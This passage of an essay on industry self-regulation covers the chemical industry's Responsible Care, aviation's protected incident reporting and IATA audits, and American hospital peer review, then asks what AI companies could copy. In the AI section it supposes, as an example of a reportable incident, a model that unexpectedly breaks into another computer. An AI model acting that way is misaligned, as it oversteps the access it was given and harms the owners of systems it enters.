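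These estimates are valid only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. If Dow's engineers apply in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey, the New Jersey plant affects pollution in Louisiana directly, and the method can't separate that effect from the effect of membership. Statistical tests did not reveal a problem, but the researchers acknowledge that no test can prove such a method valid.

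Regulators may also have inspected members less often, or companies may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up. The study could not establish whether either explains the increase.

### Accidents

In a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran got a much better result for accidents. They counted 304 workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, over 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant operating for one year).

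Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members tended to run larger and more polluting plants, which may be more dangerous whether or not their owners join. To correct for this, the researchers used a rule that required chemical plants to install equipment to control certain hazardous air pollutants. A company whose releases consisted largely of these pollutants had to reduce them anyway, so it could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The equipment destroys or absorbs fumes before they reach the outside air but does little to prevent falls, fires or a dangerous build-up of pressure, so the researchers argue that the rule affected accidents only by affecting who joined.

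By this method, members' plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69 per cent. The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because a result this strong would appear by chance 5 to 10 per cent of the time if the programme had done nothing. Fatal accidents alone did not clearly fall.

The estimate also implies that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. The model's results are inconsistent too. It estimates that, without the programme, members' plants would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants related to process safety or the programme's codes, which is impossible because the total for all accidents is only 4.31. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was much smaller,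 at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but the number is uncertain.

Any benefit may also have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the programme helped only its early members, or that other companies had caught up. The US workplace safety regulator had introduced rules on dangerous chemical processes in 1992 that applied to both members and non-members.

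### Why the programme might prevent accidents but not pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a voluntary programme works better for preventing accidents than for reducing pollution, because a company gains more from preventing accidents and spends less to do it. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant, injure its staff and raise its insurance costs. Managers can make one less likely by focusing more on safety and correcting mistakes, and workers have good reason to cooperate because they are the most likely to get hurt. Reducing pollution, by contrast, often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the benefits go to people outside the company.

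If preventing accidents saves a company money, as preventing emergency shutdowns does for nuclear plants, mild disapproval from other chief executives may be enough to change what the company does. Disapproval is less likely to be enough to make it cut pollution. Managers may also have put most of their effort into preventing another disaster because the programme began as a response to Bhopal.

Customers and investors did not make up for the lack of peer penalties on polluters, since share-price studies by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly and by Brady and colleagues found little sign that polluters lose reputation. Members that want protection are therefore probably seeking it mainly from courts and regulators, which fits King and Lenox's idea that companies used the code to show they had not been negligent. A programme that makes regulators more lenient can therefore weaken the one serious penalty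 that polluters face.

### Protecting the industry's name

Responsible Care did better at its other aim, limiting the harm that one chemical company's accident did to the others. Barnett and King found that an accident at one company lowered other companies' share prices more after the industry's crisis, and less after the industry set up Responsible Care. This suggests that the programme made investors less likely to treat one company's accident as a reason to sell shares in the others.

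The lower damage does not necessarily mean that members had become safer. Investors in an uninvolved company may sell because they think it has the same faults, or because they expect the government to impose new rules on the whole industry. A programme that persuades politicians that the industry is dealing with the problem can ease the fear of new rules without changing how any plant operates. King and Lenox had already pointed out this weakness. Chemical companies share a reputation, which their association can protect by changing what people think, whereas fishermen who overfish can protect their catch only by fishing less.

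The pollution studies suggest that the public gained less than the industry did, since the industry's reputation regained some of its protective effect while members polluted no less than they would have outside the programme. The industry's record on accidents may have justified some of that recovery in reputation. Other changes, such as the 1992 safety rules or fading memories of Bhopal, could also have contributed, and the timing alone isn't enough to separate their effects from the programme's.

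Protecting an industry's shared reputation can weaken companies' reasons to police each other. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that would take $500 million off another company's value. That company's expected loss is $10 million a year, so persuading the rival to halve the risk would save it $5 million a year. If the industry instead halves the damage that an accident does to other companies' value, the company saves the same amount, but the rival's neighbours are no safer. Halving the rival's risk would then save the company only another $2.5 million a year.

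King nevertheless thinks the world needs such schemes. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, he argues that companies "can regulate where nations cannot", because they operate across borders and often have more money than governments. This mattered at Bhopal, where an American company's plant was in India. But a company's international reach helps people abroad only if the programme changes what happens at its plants.

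### Outside auditors

King and Lenox proposed that outsiders who understood the industry should inspect companies and penalise them. They doubted that a trade association could do this, because it has limited power over its members and companies might use penalties against their rivals. According to Li and colleagues, by 2002 the association had its own reasons to change the programme, having recognised that regulation had caught up with the code, outside support had declined, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme.

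In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council decided to require its members to be certified by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificates, which they then had to renew every three years. They could be audited against Responsible Care's own management system alone or also against ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

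Two studies compared plants before and after the change using difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. Suppose yearly accidents per 100 plants fell from 1.5 to 1.2 among members and from 1.1 to 0.9 among non-members. The method would attribute a reduction of 0.1 to certification, because members improved by 0.3 and non-members by 0.2.

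In the published version of *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied emissions from 821 plants over the same years and also found no discernible effect on average.

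The result for accidents does not rule out a modest benefit. At the rate in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, 300 plants would have about 23 serious accidents in six years. If certification prevented a fifth of these, the total would fall by about five, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues suggested that certification could improve only what the programme had neglected. They argued that auditors added little to accident prevention, because companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents, but that certification seemed to have reduced pollution. They based the claim about pollution on an early draft of the emissions study, and the published version did not support it.

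A more likely explanation is that the auditors certified how companies managed safety and pollution, not how much they polluted or how often they had accidents. A company could have all the required procedures and still set itself an easy target. If it lost almost nothing when an auditor found a fault, it also had little reason to spend money fixing it.

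## Aviation: crash losses, protected incident reports and audits that can exclude an airline

Chemical companies lost almost nothing when an independent auditor found a fault. Passengers and investors also punish airlines only mildly for crashes, even though an airline's customers are on board when a precaution fails and other travellers can book with a competitor afterwards. The industry relies more on forgiving most mistakes that pilots and air traffic controllers report themselves, and on a safety audit that its main trade association requires members to pass.

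### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of an accident, but not against passengers staying away. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) estimated how far demand fell below its expected level after an accident. They found little or no effect for crashes before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak evidence of one for later crashes.

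Airlines' share values fell after crashes by more than chance would explain, but the average loss was $4.5 million, which is small compared with the harm a crash does to society. Suppose a precaution would reduce an airline's yearly chance of a crash by 0.1 percentage points. At that average loss, it would save shareholders an expected $4,500 a year. If a crash would kill 100 people, it would also save one life every ten years on average. An airline that considered only its share price would not pay $10,000 a year for it.

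Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's shares fell after crashes that were its fault, but found no clear fall after other crashes. They traced part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and attributed the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. So investors distinguish carelessness from bad luck, and insurers impose part of the penalty even if passengers take no notice. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, agree that share prices move a lot after accidents, but attribute this to investors treating airline shares as short-term investments. They conclude that the losses give airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

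The weak response from passengers is surprising, given that Armour and colleagues found large reputational losses when British financial firms harmed their own customers. Crashes may be too rare for travellers to learn much from a single one about which airline is safer. Before deregulation, the government also restricted competition on many routes, so some passengers had little choice of airline.

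A crash can benefit an airline's competitors. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), Bosch, Eckard and Singal found that airlines flying many of the same routes tended to gain as passengers switched to them, while airlines with little overlap tended to lose because some people flew less. Nuclear operators all lose when one of them has an accident, so each has a reason to correct the others. An airline's closest competitors know most about how it flies, but they may have the least to lose from its failure.

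### Why the industry forgives most reported errors

In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington flew into a hillside in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same high ground six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those at other airlines. The accident at Three Mile Island also involved a danger that another company already knew about.

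Often only the crew know about a near miss, and they have good reason to keep quiet if they could lose their licences by reporting it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a scheme for reporting near collisions that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started in 1968 with a promise of immunity. The agency withdrew the promise after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme.

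When the FAA tried again in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed the new programme because they suspected the agency of having manipulated or left out data from the earlier one. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the space agency, which also studies aviation and has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The organisations agreed to recommend the programme after the FAA offered reporters immunity and anonymity and made some changes, including removing all references to individual airlines from the database. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Its designers had expected 2,000 reports a year but were soon getting more than 5,000.

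This arrangement is an example of *protected reporting*, a rule that people who report an incident aren't punished for what they report, within stated limits. Because the database doesn't identify airlines, nobody can use it to find out which one has the most errors. The industry gave up a possible reputational penalty in exchange for learning about hazards that all airlines face.

### How a report travels through the American system

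A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude can send NASA a form describing what happened, under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who notices a danger can do the same.

NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They forward either kind to the FAA with the names left in. Crime reports also go to the Justice Department, and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The pilot's report describes neither, so they can telephone her for details and then return the strip of the form that carries her name, stamped with the time they received it, without keeping a copy. They also delete anything in the text that could identify her or anyone she mentions. If the danger is urgent, they send a version without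 names to the FAA and others who need to know.

The FAA may not use her report, or anything it learns from it, to take action against her. It may still discover the error in another way, for instance from radar records. In that case it can record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
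- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

The stamped strip gives her that proof. A pilot who knowingly ignored the instruction would get no waiver, however quickly he reported it.

The reports can uncover hazards that disciplining pilots would leave in place. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night who was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before a controller told him it was 4,800 feet. NASA had received a similar report from another pilot, so it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

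The number of reports is a poor measure of how much anyone learns from them. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20 per cent of the reports NASA receives end up in the database. NASA's advisory committee praised the reporting system in 1979 but admitted that it had not yet significantly changed how aviation organisations worked.

### Denmark removes protection, then restores it

Denmark provides the clearest before-and-after evidence. Christensen (2007), an official at the country's aviation authority, explains in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that in 1997 the freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Airlines protested, and by 1998 the number of reports had dropped to half its 1996 level.

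Two years later, the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association went on national television to explain why his members were not reporting incidents. Parliament then unanimously passed a law, which took effect in August 2001, that required pilots, controllers and other licence holders to report incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected reporters from punishment. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online library on aviation safety, reporters have to file within 72 hours, and the law gives no protection for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching the confidentiality of a report is an offence.

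The law also gives people a reason to report incidents that someone else may have noticed. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps her immunity as long as she reports it too. If she doesn't, she can be fined for not reporting and has no protection for the mistake.

Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international panel of airlines, unions and regulators. Most of the increase came from less serious events. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of such events stayed the same, controllers had previously reported only about a third of them.

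Reports by pilots rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Across all groups, the authority received 3,617 reports in 2002. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so the rise was more than a brief response to publicity.

These figures can't show how much of the increase was due to immunity, because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time. Air traffic managers also briefed their staff extensively and let them report electronically. Some of the rise may have been a recovery from the earlier fall. If pilots' reports were still at the 1998 level when the law changed, an increase of 75 per cent would have left them below the 1996 level.

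The fall after 1997 is better evidence for the effect of confidentiality, because Denmark had not yet changed the duty to report. A Dutch case also supports this. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, linked the case to a 50 per cent fall in reports, according to the journalist Moxon. Dekker and Laursen describe a similar pattern elsewhere, in which reports increase greatly when systems become confidential and can stop completely when reporters face exposure in court.

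A general European trend is unlikely to explain the Danish increase. FlightGlobal reported that a study of air traffic safety found improvement in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. A Eurocontrol director blamed the lack of legal protection, in most European states, for people who report incidents. The comparison is rough because those states differed from Denmark in other ways.

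It is harder to tell whether the extra reports made Danish aviation safer. They did help the authority discover that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, perhaps because the campaign drew attention to them, and then fell to 9 in 2006. Total reports held steady, which suggests the decline was real, but the numbers are small and there was no similar airport for comparison.

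### Whether immunity shelters the careless

Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to end the American system's immunity in 1979. Under the original rules, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident, even if others had witnessed the violation. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116, or about a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also claimed that the reports mostly described problems the FAA already knew about.

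John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed how far immunity was to blame for the blocked cases. In about 28 per cent of them, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40 per cent, he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. NASA's managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries and found a matching report for only 175. Of those, 21 involved deliberate acts or other matters that immunity had never covered, so the inspectors could have pursued them.

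Bond's objection was still partly right, because repeat offenders could escape punishment by filing a form each time. Under the compromise that followed, a report protected only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no previous violation under the programme. The FAA also began to complete its investigations and record violations even when it could not impose a penalty. As a result, a pilot's first honest mistake brings her little punishment if she reports it, but she can be punished if she makes another. This resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting fisheries and irrigation systems, except that an offender has to report the first breach to be treated leniently.

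The hardest cases are careless acts that were not deliberate. GAIN Working Group E quotes lawyers on both sides, including the American Law Institute's argument that the threat of punishment gives people an extra reason to take care before they act. The opposing argument is that people can't be deterred from taking a risk they don't notice. The first argument has some force, because people can decide in advance to rest properly or check their work. But a pilot already has a powerful reason to take care, since she will be on board if the aircraft crashes. Punishing her carelessness therefore probably adds less to safety than her reports do. This reasoning is weaker for controllers and managers, who stay on the ground.

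New Zealand's aviation authority reserves punishment for recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The country's law also made carelessness an offence, and the authority believed this was why many people hesitated to report.

The substitution test is one way to separate blameless mistakes from culpable ones. If another well-motivated person with similar skills could have made the same error in the same circumstances, blame is usually inappropriate. The psychologist James Reason included the test in a decision tree for judging unsafe acts.

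The test's result can depend on whom the investigators ask. Suppose all the mechanics at one airline skip a check to save time, while mechanics at other airlines always do it. If one of them is investigated, colleagues would say they would have done the same, but mechanics elsewhere would say they wouldn't have. The test may then rightly clear the individual, but somebody still has to deal with the airline that treats the shortcut as normal. Confidential reports that don't identify the airline are badly suited to that.

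### Losing a place on the audit register

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the main trade association for airlines, has a stronger sanction because its members must pass its Operational Safety Audit. IATA introduced the audit in 2003 and later made it a condition of membership. Auditors check flight operations, maintenance, cabin safety and other work against a common set of standards. Once an airline has corrected any faults they find, it goes on a public register, and it must renew its registration regularly. Airlines outside IATA can also register.

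The audit was partly intended to save airlines from having to inspect each other. An airline that sells seats on a partner's flights puts its own name on journeys it doesn't operate, so it wants assurance that the partner is safe. Many airlines now accept registration as evidence of this. An airline that loses its registration can therefore lose partners and ticket sales as well as its membership.

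This makes the sanction relatively easy to impose. An airline that drops an unregistered partner protects its own customers and reputation, so it has a reason to act even if no other airline does. Airlines therefore have less incentive to leave the punishment to others than chemical companies had, since those companies gained little by confronting a polluter. But losing registration doesn't ground an airline, because only governments can do that, and a carrier with few foreign partners may be able to manage without being registered.

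IATA's safety reports have generally shown lower accident rates for registered airlines than for unregistered ones. That doesn't prove that the audit prevents accidents, because safer airlines find it easier to pass and have more reason to apply. In a hypothetical group of 100 airlines with equal numbers of flights, half are well run and have one accident per million flights, and the other half have three. If 40 of the well-run airlines and 10 of the others register, the registered airlines will average 1.4 accidents per million flights and the unregistered ones 2.6. The unregistered airlines' rate is almost twice as high, even though the audit hasn't prevented any accidents in this example.

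Registered airlines may also have newer aircraft or fly to better-equipped airports. Researchers could remove much of this bias by following the same airlines before and after they register, particularly where a government makes registration compulsory.

The audit's entry standard reverses the pattern in Responsible Care, whose early members polluted more than other firms. If safer airlines are more likely to register, travellers and partners can learn something about an airline's safety from whether it is registered, even if the audit doesn't make airlines safer. Registration works as a signal as long as the auditors turn unsafe airlines away.

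### What AI companies could copy

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) bases its case for learning from aviation on the claim that industry consortia have been key to making flying safer. The paper draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It argues that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' expertise and resources to deal with new risks. It makes two recommendations to national regulators and five to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

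The history of incident reporting supports a narrower claim, because governments supplied much of what made reporting work. The FAA pays for the American system and grants the immunity. Denmark needed an act of parliament to protect people who reported incidents from prosecution and keep their reports out of the newspapers. An AI industry body could promise not to expel or criticise a member over an incident it reported, but it couldn't protect that member from prosecutors, regulators or people suing it. Simpson and colleagues are therefore right to address regulators as well as companies.

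Aviation's immunity also mostly covers individuals who made a mistake, whereas many decisions about AI safety are deliberate choices by a company. If AI companies adopted the American rules, a developer could be protected for reporting that its model had unexpectedly broken into another computer, but not for reporting that it had knowingly skipped a safety test to release a model sooner. Protection in the second case would give companies an easy way to excuse deliberate decisions.

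Anonymity would also be harder to provide in the proposed exchange for AI incidents. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides her among thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a useful description of an incident might reveal which company it came from. Rivals could then use the report against that company, which would give other companies a reason not to report their own incidents.

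Differing safety norms hinder punishment more than reporting. Pilots and the FAA share a rulebook that defines violations, and AI companies have no rulebook they all accept. But the Danish authority also gave each profession a list of events to report, such as an aircraft entering a runway without permission, whether or not anyone was at fault. AI companies could agree on a similar list while still disagreeing about which precautions they should take. The reports might then settle some of those disagreements by showing how often things go wrong.

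An audit like IATA's would require more agreement, since auditors need a standard to apply. It would also need customers or business partners that refused to deal with an unregistered developer. Airlines refuse unregistered partners because a partner's crash would hurt passengers who had bought tickets from the refusing airline. A business that builds a product on an AI model has a similar reason to refuse if the model's failures would harm its own customers, but much less reason if they would mainly harm strangers.

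## Hospitals: peer review used against competitors, and peer review not used at all

Unlike airline pilots, who gain little when a colleague loses her licence, doctors can gain a good deal, because many American doctors run their own practices and compete for patients with the colleagues whose work they judge.

A doctor in private practice needs a hospital's permission, known as *privileges*, to treat patients there. When someone complains about a doctor's work, a committee of the hospital's medical staff examines the cases and can recommend that the hospital restrict or end those privileges. The doctor can usually ask for a hearing before other doctors, and the hospital's governing board makes the final decision. A surgeon who loses privileges at the only hospital in the area may have to move away.

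Committee members need medical knowledge to tell a bad surgeon from an unlucky one, so the best-qualified reviewers often work in the surgeon's specialty. They are also the people most likely to compete with the surgeon. Nuclear inspectors rarely had this conflict of interest, because most utilities served separate regions.

### A surgeon who left the clinic

The best-known case of peer review used against a competitor began in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people with one hospital. The U.S. Supreme Court described the facts in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). Most of the hospital's medical staff were partners or employees of a private group practice, the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, joined the clinic in 1972. A year later the partners offered him a partnership, but he declined and started a competing practice.

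The clinic's doctors then almost stopped dealing with him. They sent patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away, even when the clinic had no general surgeon of its own. They often refused to give him second opinions, and the clinic's surgeons would not provide backup cover for his patients. They also criticised him repeatedly for failing to obtain second opinions and cover, though their own refusals had made both harder to get.

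In 1979 one of the partners, Gary Boelling, complained that Patrick had left a patient with a newly hired associate, who then left the patient unattended. The hospital's committee passed this and other cases to the state's medical licensing board. Another partner, Franklin Russell, chaired the board's investigating committee and drafted the reprimand that the board issued. The board withdrew it after Patrick went to court.

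Two years later, a clinic surgeon asked the hospital's committee to review Patrick's privileges. The committee recommended ending them because his care fell below the hospital's standards. Patrick demanded a hearing. Boelling chaired the panel of five, whose members refused to testify about any bias against Patrick. He resigned before they reached a decision.

He sued the partners under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which also limits what competing AI companies can agree among themselves. The judge told the jurors to find for him only if the partners had specifically intended to injure or destroy competition. The jury found for him and awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled to $1.95 million, as antitrust law requires.

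The jury had to decide why the partners acted, so its verdict does not establish that Patrick was a good surgeon. A complaint can be true and still serve a competitor's interests. A court has to infer motive from how people behaved, whereas experimenters can identify antisocial punishment by comparing the punisher's and target's contributions.

The appeal court found substantial evidence that the partners had acted in bad faith, and called their conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional", but it overturned the award under the *state action doctrine*. This doctrine exempts private conduct from antitrust law if the conduct carries out a policy the state has clearly expressed and the state actively supervises that conduct. Oregon required hospitals to have peer review, and the appeal court believed that the state supervised it.

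All eight Supreme Court justices who took part disagreed and held that the partners had no immunity. State officials could make a hospital set up a peer review procedure, and the licensing board was notified of decisions to end a doctor's privileges, but neither could overturn those decisions. Oregon's courts might not hear an appeal, and if they did, they would check only that the procedure was reasonable and that some evidence supported the result.

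The partners had warned that the threat of antitrust claims would keep doctors from taking part in honest reviews. This is a serious second-order free-riding problem because a reviewer gains little personally from removing a dangerous colleague but may have to pay a large sum if the colleague sues. The justices replied that this was a matter for Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Peer Review Teams That Censure Doctors Can Be Sued for Damages* reports that California's medical association also asked its state legislature for more protection.

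### Immunity in exchange for reports

Congress had already acted by then. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 came too late to cover Patrick's case, but it protects later reviewers from having to pay damages if they meet four conditions, which the U.S. Code sets out:

- They reasonably believed that their action would improve the quality of care.
- They made a reasonable effort to find out the facts.
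- They gave the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that were fair in the circumstances.
- They reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. A hospital can satisfy the third condition by following a model procedure that keeps the doctor's direct competitors off the hearing panel, a requirement Boelling's panel would not have met.

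The Act's protection is strong. In a Florida case extracted in UNLV's *Chapter 4.D.1*, teaching material on boycotts by medical staff, a hospital ended a doctor's privileges. A jury decided that the hospital had broken its own bylaws and awarded him nearly $4.2 million. In 1994 an appeal court overturned the award because the Act protected the hospital. Courts generally ask whether the evidence made the reviewers' belief reasonable, not whether they disliked the doctor. Reviewers with good evidence against a competitor are therefore generally protected, even if they also want him gone.

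A doctor who accuses rivals of instigating an investigation also needs evidence. National Law Review's *When Resignation Equals Surrender* describes an orthopaedic surgeon who made this claim about rival surgeons. In 2019 a federal court rejected it as speculative because he offered only his own suspicions.

In return for immunity, hospitals must tell the government which doctors they have punished. Previously, a doctor in trouble could move to another hospital or state and leave the record behind. Since September 1990, hospitals have had to notify the National Practitioner Data Bank when they restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days because of incompetence or misconduct, or when a doctor gives up privileges while under investigation. They must also search the data bank when a doctor applies to work at the hospital and every two years afterwards. The public cannot see doctors'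 names in the data bank. A hospital that repeatedly fails to report can lose its immunity for three years.

Hospitals and other health organisations use the data bank heavily. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a report by Levine and Wolfe for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts 3.8 million searches in 2007, of which 14 per cent found a record. The agency that runs the data bank estimated that new information from it affected about 48,000 decisions on licences, hospital privileges and memberships in one year.

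A data bank entry can therefore damage a doctor's whole career, even if the hospital treated the doctor unfairly. In December 2025, a federal court upheld an entry on a Maryland surgeon who had let his privileges expire during an investigation. Bloomberg Law's *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims* (2025) reports that the data bank did not have to consider whether the hospital had followed its own bylaws.

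### Hospitals that never report

The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the federal health department, found that about 75 per cent of hospitals reported no one between September 1990 and December 1993. Levine and Wolfe found that 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49 per cent) had never reported anyone by the end of 2007. The latest figure, after 33 years, is roughly 45 per cent, from the Gothamist investigation *She Felt ‘Like a Human Septic Tank.’* (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

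The falling percentage does not show that reporting improved, because a hospital leaves the count for good after a single report, so the share cannot rise among hospitals that stay open. The number of reports per year is more informative. It fell from 830 in 1991 to 532 in 2006 and averaged 650, or about one report per hospital every nine years. Before the data bank opened, the government had expected 5,000 a year and the American Medical Association 10,000.

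Some hospitals may have had nobody to report, particularly those with few doctors. In *Are clinical privileges action reports to the NPDB linked with hospital characteristics?*, Singh calculates that hospitals with at least 400 beds have about nine times the odds of reporting of those with fewer than 100. But reporting also varies with penalties, which size does not explain. A University of Washington study cited by Levine and Wolfe compared similar hospitals in different states and found that those in states with strong penalties for failing to report were 40 per cent more likely to have reported someone over five years. Most states had no penalty. The comparison could reflect other differences between the states, but it suggests that many hospitals had cases they could have reported.

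The 30-day threshold gives hospitals an easy way to avoid a report. In a survey of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, a fifth said that since the data bank opened they had made more use of measures they did not have to report. These included monitoring a doctor, requiring extra training, accepting a resignation, and imposing a penalty shorter than 31 days. Some of these may be sensible responses to a minor fault. A medical board member told Public Citizen that hospitals were granting leaves of absence instead of suspending doctors.

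Gothamist reported on a gynaecologist whose case involved several of these gaps. New York had revoked his licence in 1991, but he later obtained licences in other states. In 2004 an Oklahoma hospital suspended him and opened an investigation, then wrote to him that it had settled the matter within 30 days and had nothing to report. At a second Oklahoma hospital, the medical director looked into injuries to his patients but called this an "informal investigation". After another patient was injured in 2005, the director wrote that the gynaecologist had "voluntarily" given up one type of operation, wording that also avoided a report. The gynaecologist soon resigned. According to a lawyer's account in court records, the hospital agreed to tell anyone who asked for a reference that he had left in good standing.

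Graduated sanctions only work if someone keeps a record of earlier sanctions. A doctor suspended for 29 days at each of three hospitals looks like a first offender at all of them.

Courts have closed part of the resignation loophole. In 2023 a federal court ruled that a doctor who resigned during an investigation had surrendered his privileges, whatever he had intended. A hospital can still warn a doctor to leave before it opens an investigation. Robert Oshel, who worked at the data bank for 15 years, told Gothamist that this "happens a lot".

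Some hospitals avoid finding fault with a doctor because the doctor earns them money. At Redding Medical Center in California, two doctors performed unnecessary heart procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002, according to a 2008 study that Levine and Wolfe cite. One of them brought in so much income that he could block peer review. State inspectors and the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, found in 1999 that the hospital was not reviewing its heart surgery properly. The Joint Commission asked for corrections and accredited the hospital for three more years. The procedures continued until the FBI, acting on a whistleblower's complaint, raided the hospital in 2002.

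Financial interest can explain both Redding and Astoria. In Astoria, Patrick was taking business from the doctors who reviewed him, and the Redding hospital made money from the doctors it should have restrained. When reviewers share in the profits, a doctor's chance of punishment may depend more on who gains from his work than on how safe it is.

### Published death rates and the patients surgeons refuse

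When colleagues are reluctant to act against a poor surgeon, publishing results might let patients punish the surgeon by going elsewhere. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate from heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. A bypass, which carries blood around a blocked artery, is riskier for patients who are already very ill, so both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were.

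The adjustment can only use what the records contain. Surgeons can see that one patient's diabetes is much worse than another's even if the records describe both the same way, so they can improve their scores by refusing the sicker patient. Suppose a surgeon treats 80 mildly ill patients with a 1 per cent risk of death and 20 severely ill patients with a 10 per cent risk, and the records do not distinguish the two groups. On average, 2.8 of the 100 die. If the surgeon refuses the severe cases, the published death rate falls from 2.8 per cent to 1 per cent. But if a fifth of the refused patients die without the operation, total deaths rise to 4.8.

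Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect in records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They used difference-in-differences, with the other states as the comparison group. For each hospital, they estimated an equation that can be simplified to

ln(*h*) = state effect + year effect + *k* × *L* + other factors

where *h* is how ill the hospital's bypass patients were on average before treatment. *L* is 1 once the published scores could affect decisions, from 1991 in New York and 1993 in Pennsylvania, and 0 otherwise. A value of −0.05 for *k* would mean that bypass patients were about 5 per cent less ill than the trend elsewhere predicted.

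Dranove and colleagues then studied everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but heart attack patients usually go to the nearest hospital as an emergency, so publishing scores should not change the mix of patients in this group. About 16 per cent of the elderly patients had a bypass in 1994. By following the whole group, the researchers could include the outcomes of patients whom surgeons turned away.

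Bypass operations shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones, and the total number of operations rose. Patients also became better matched to hospitals. But treatment cost more, and health outcomes got worse, especially among the sickest patients. According to the University of Bristol's summary, severely ill patients received less effective treatments that the scores did not cover. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said that published scores had led them to accept only healthier patients for bypasses. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 per cent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

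Earlier studies had reached much more positive conclusions. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that care in New York improved greatly after publication. Other researchers found that poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained patients.

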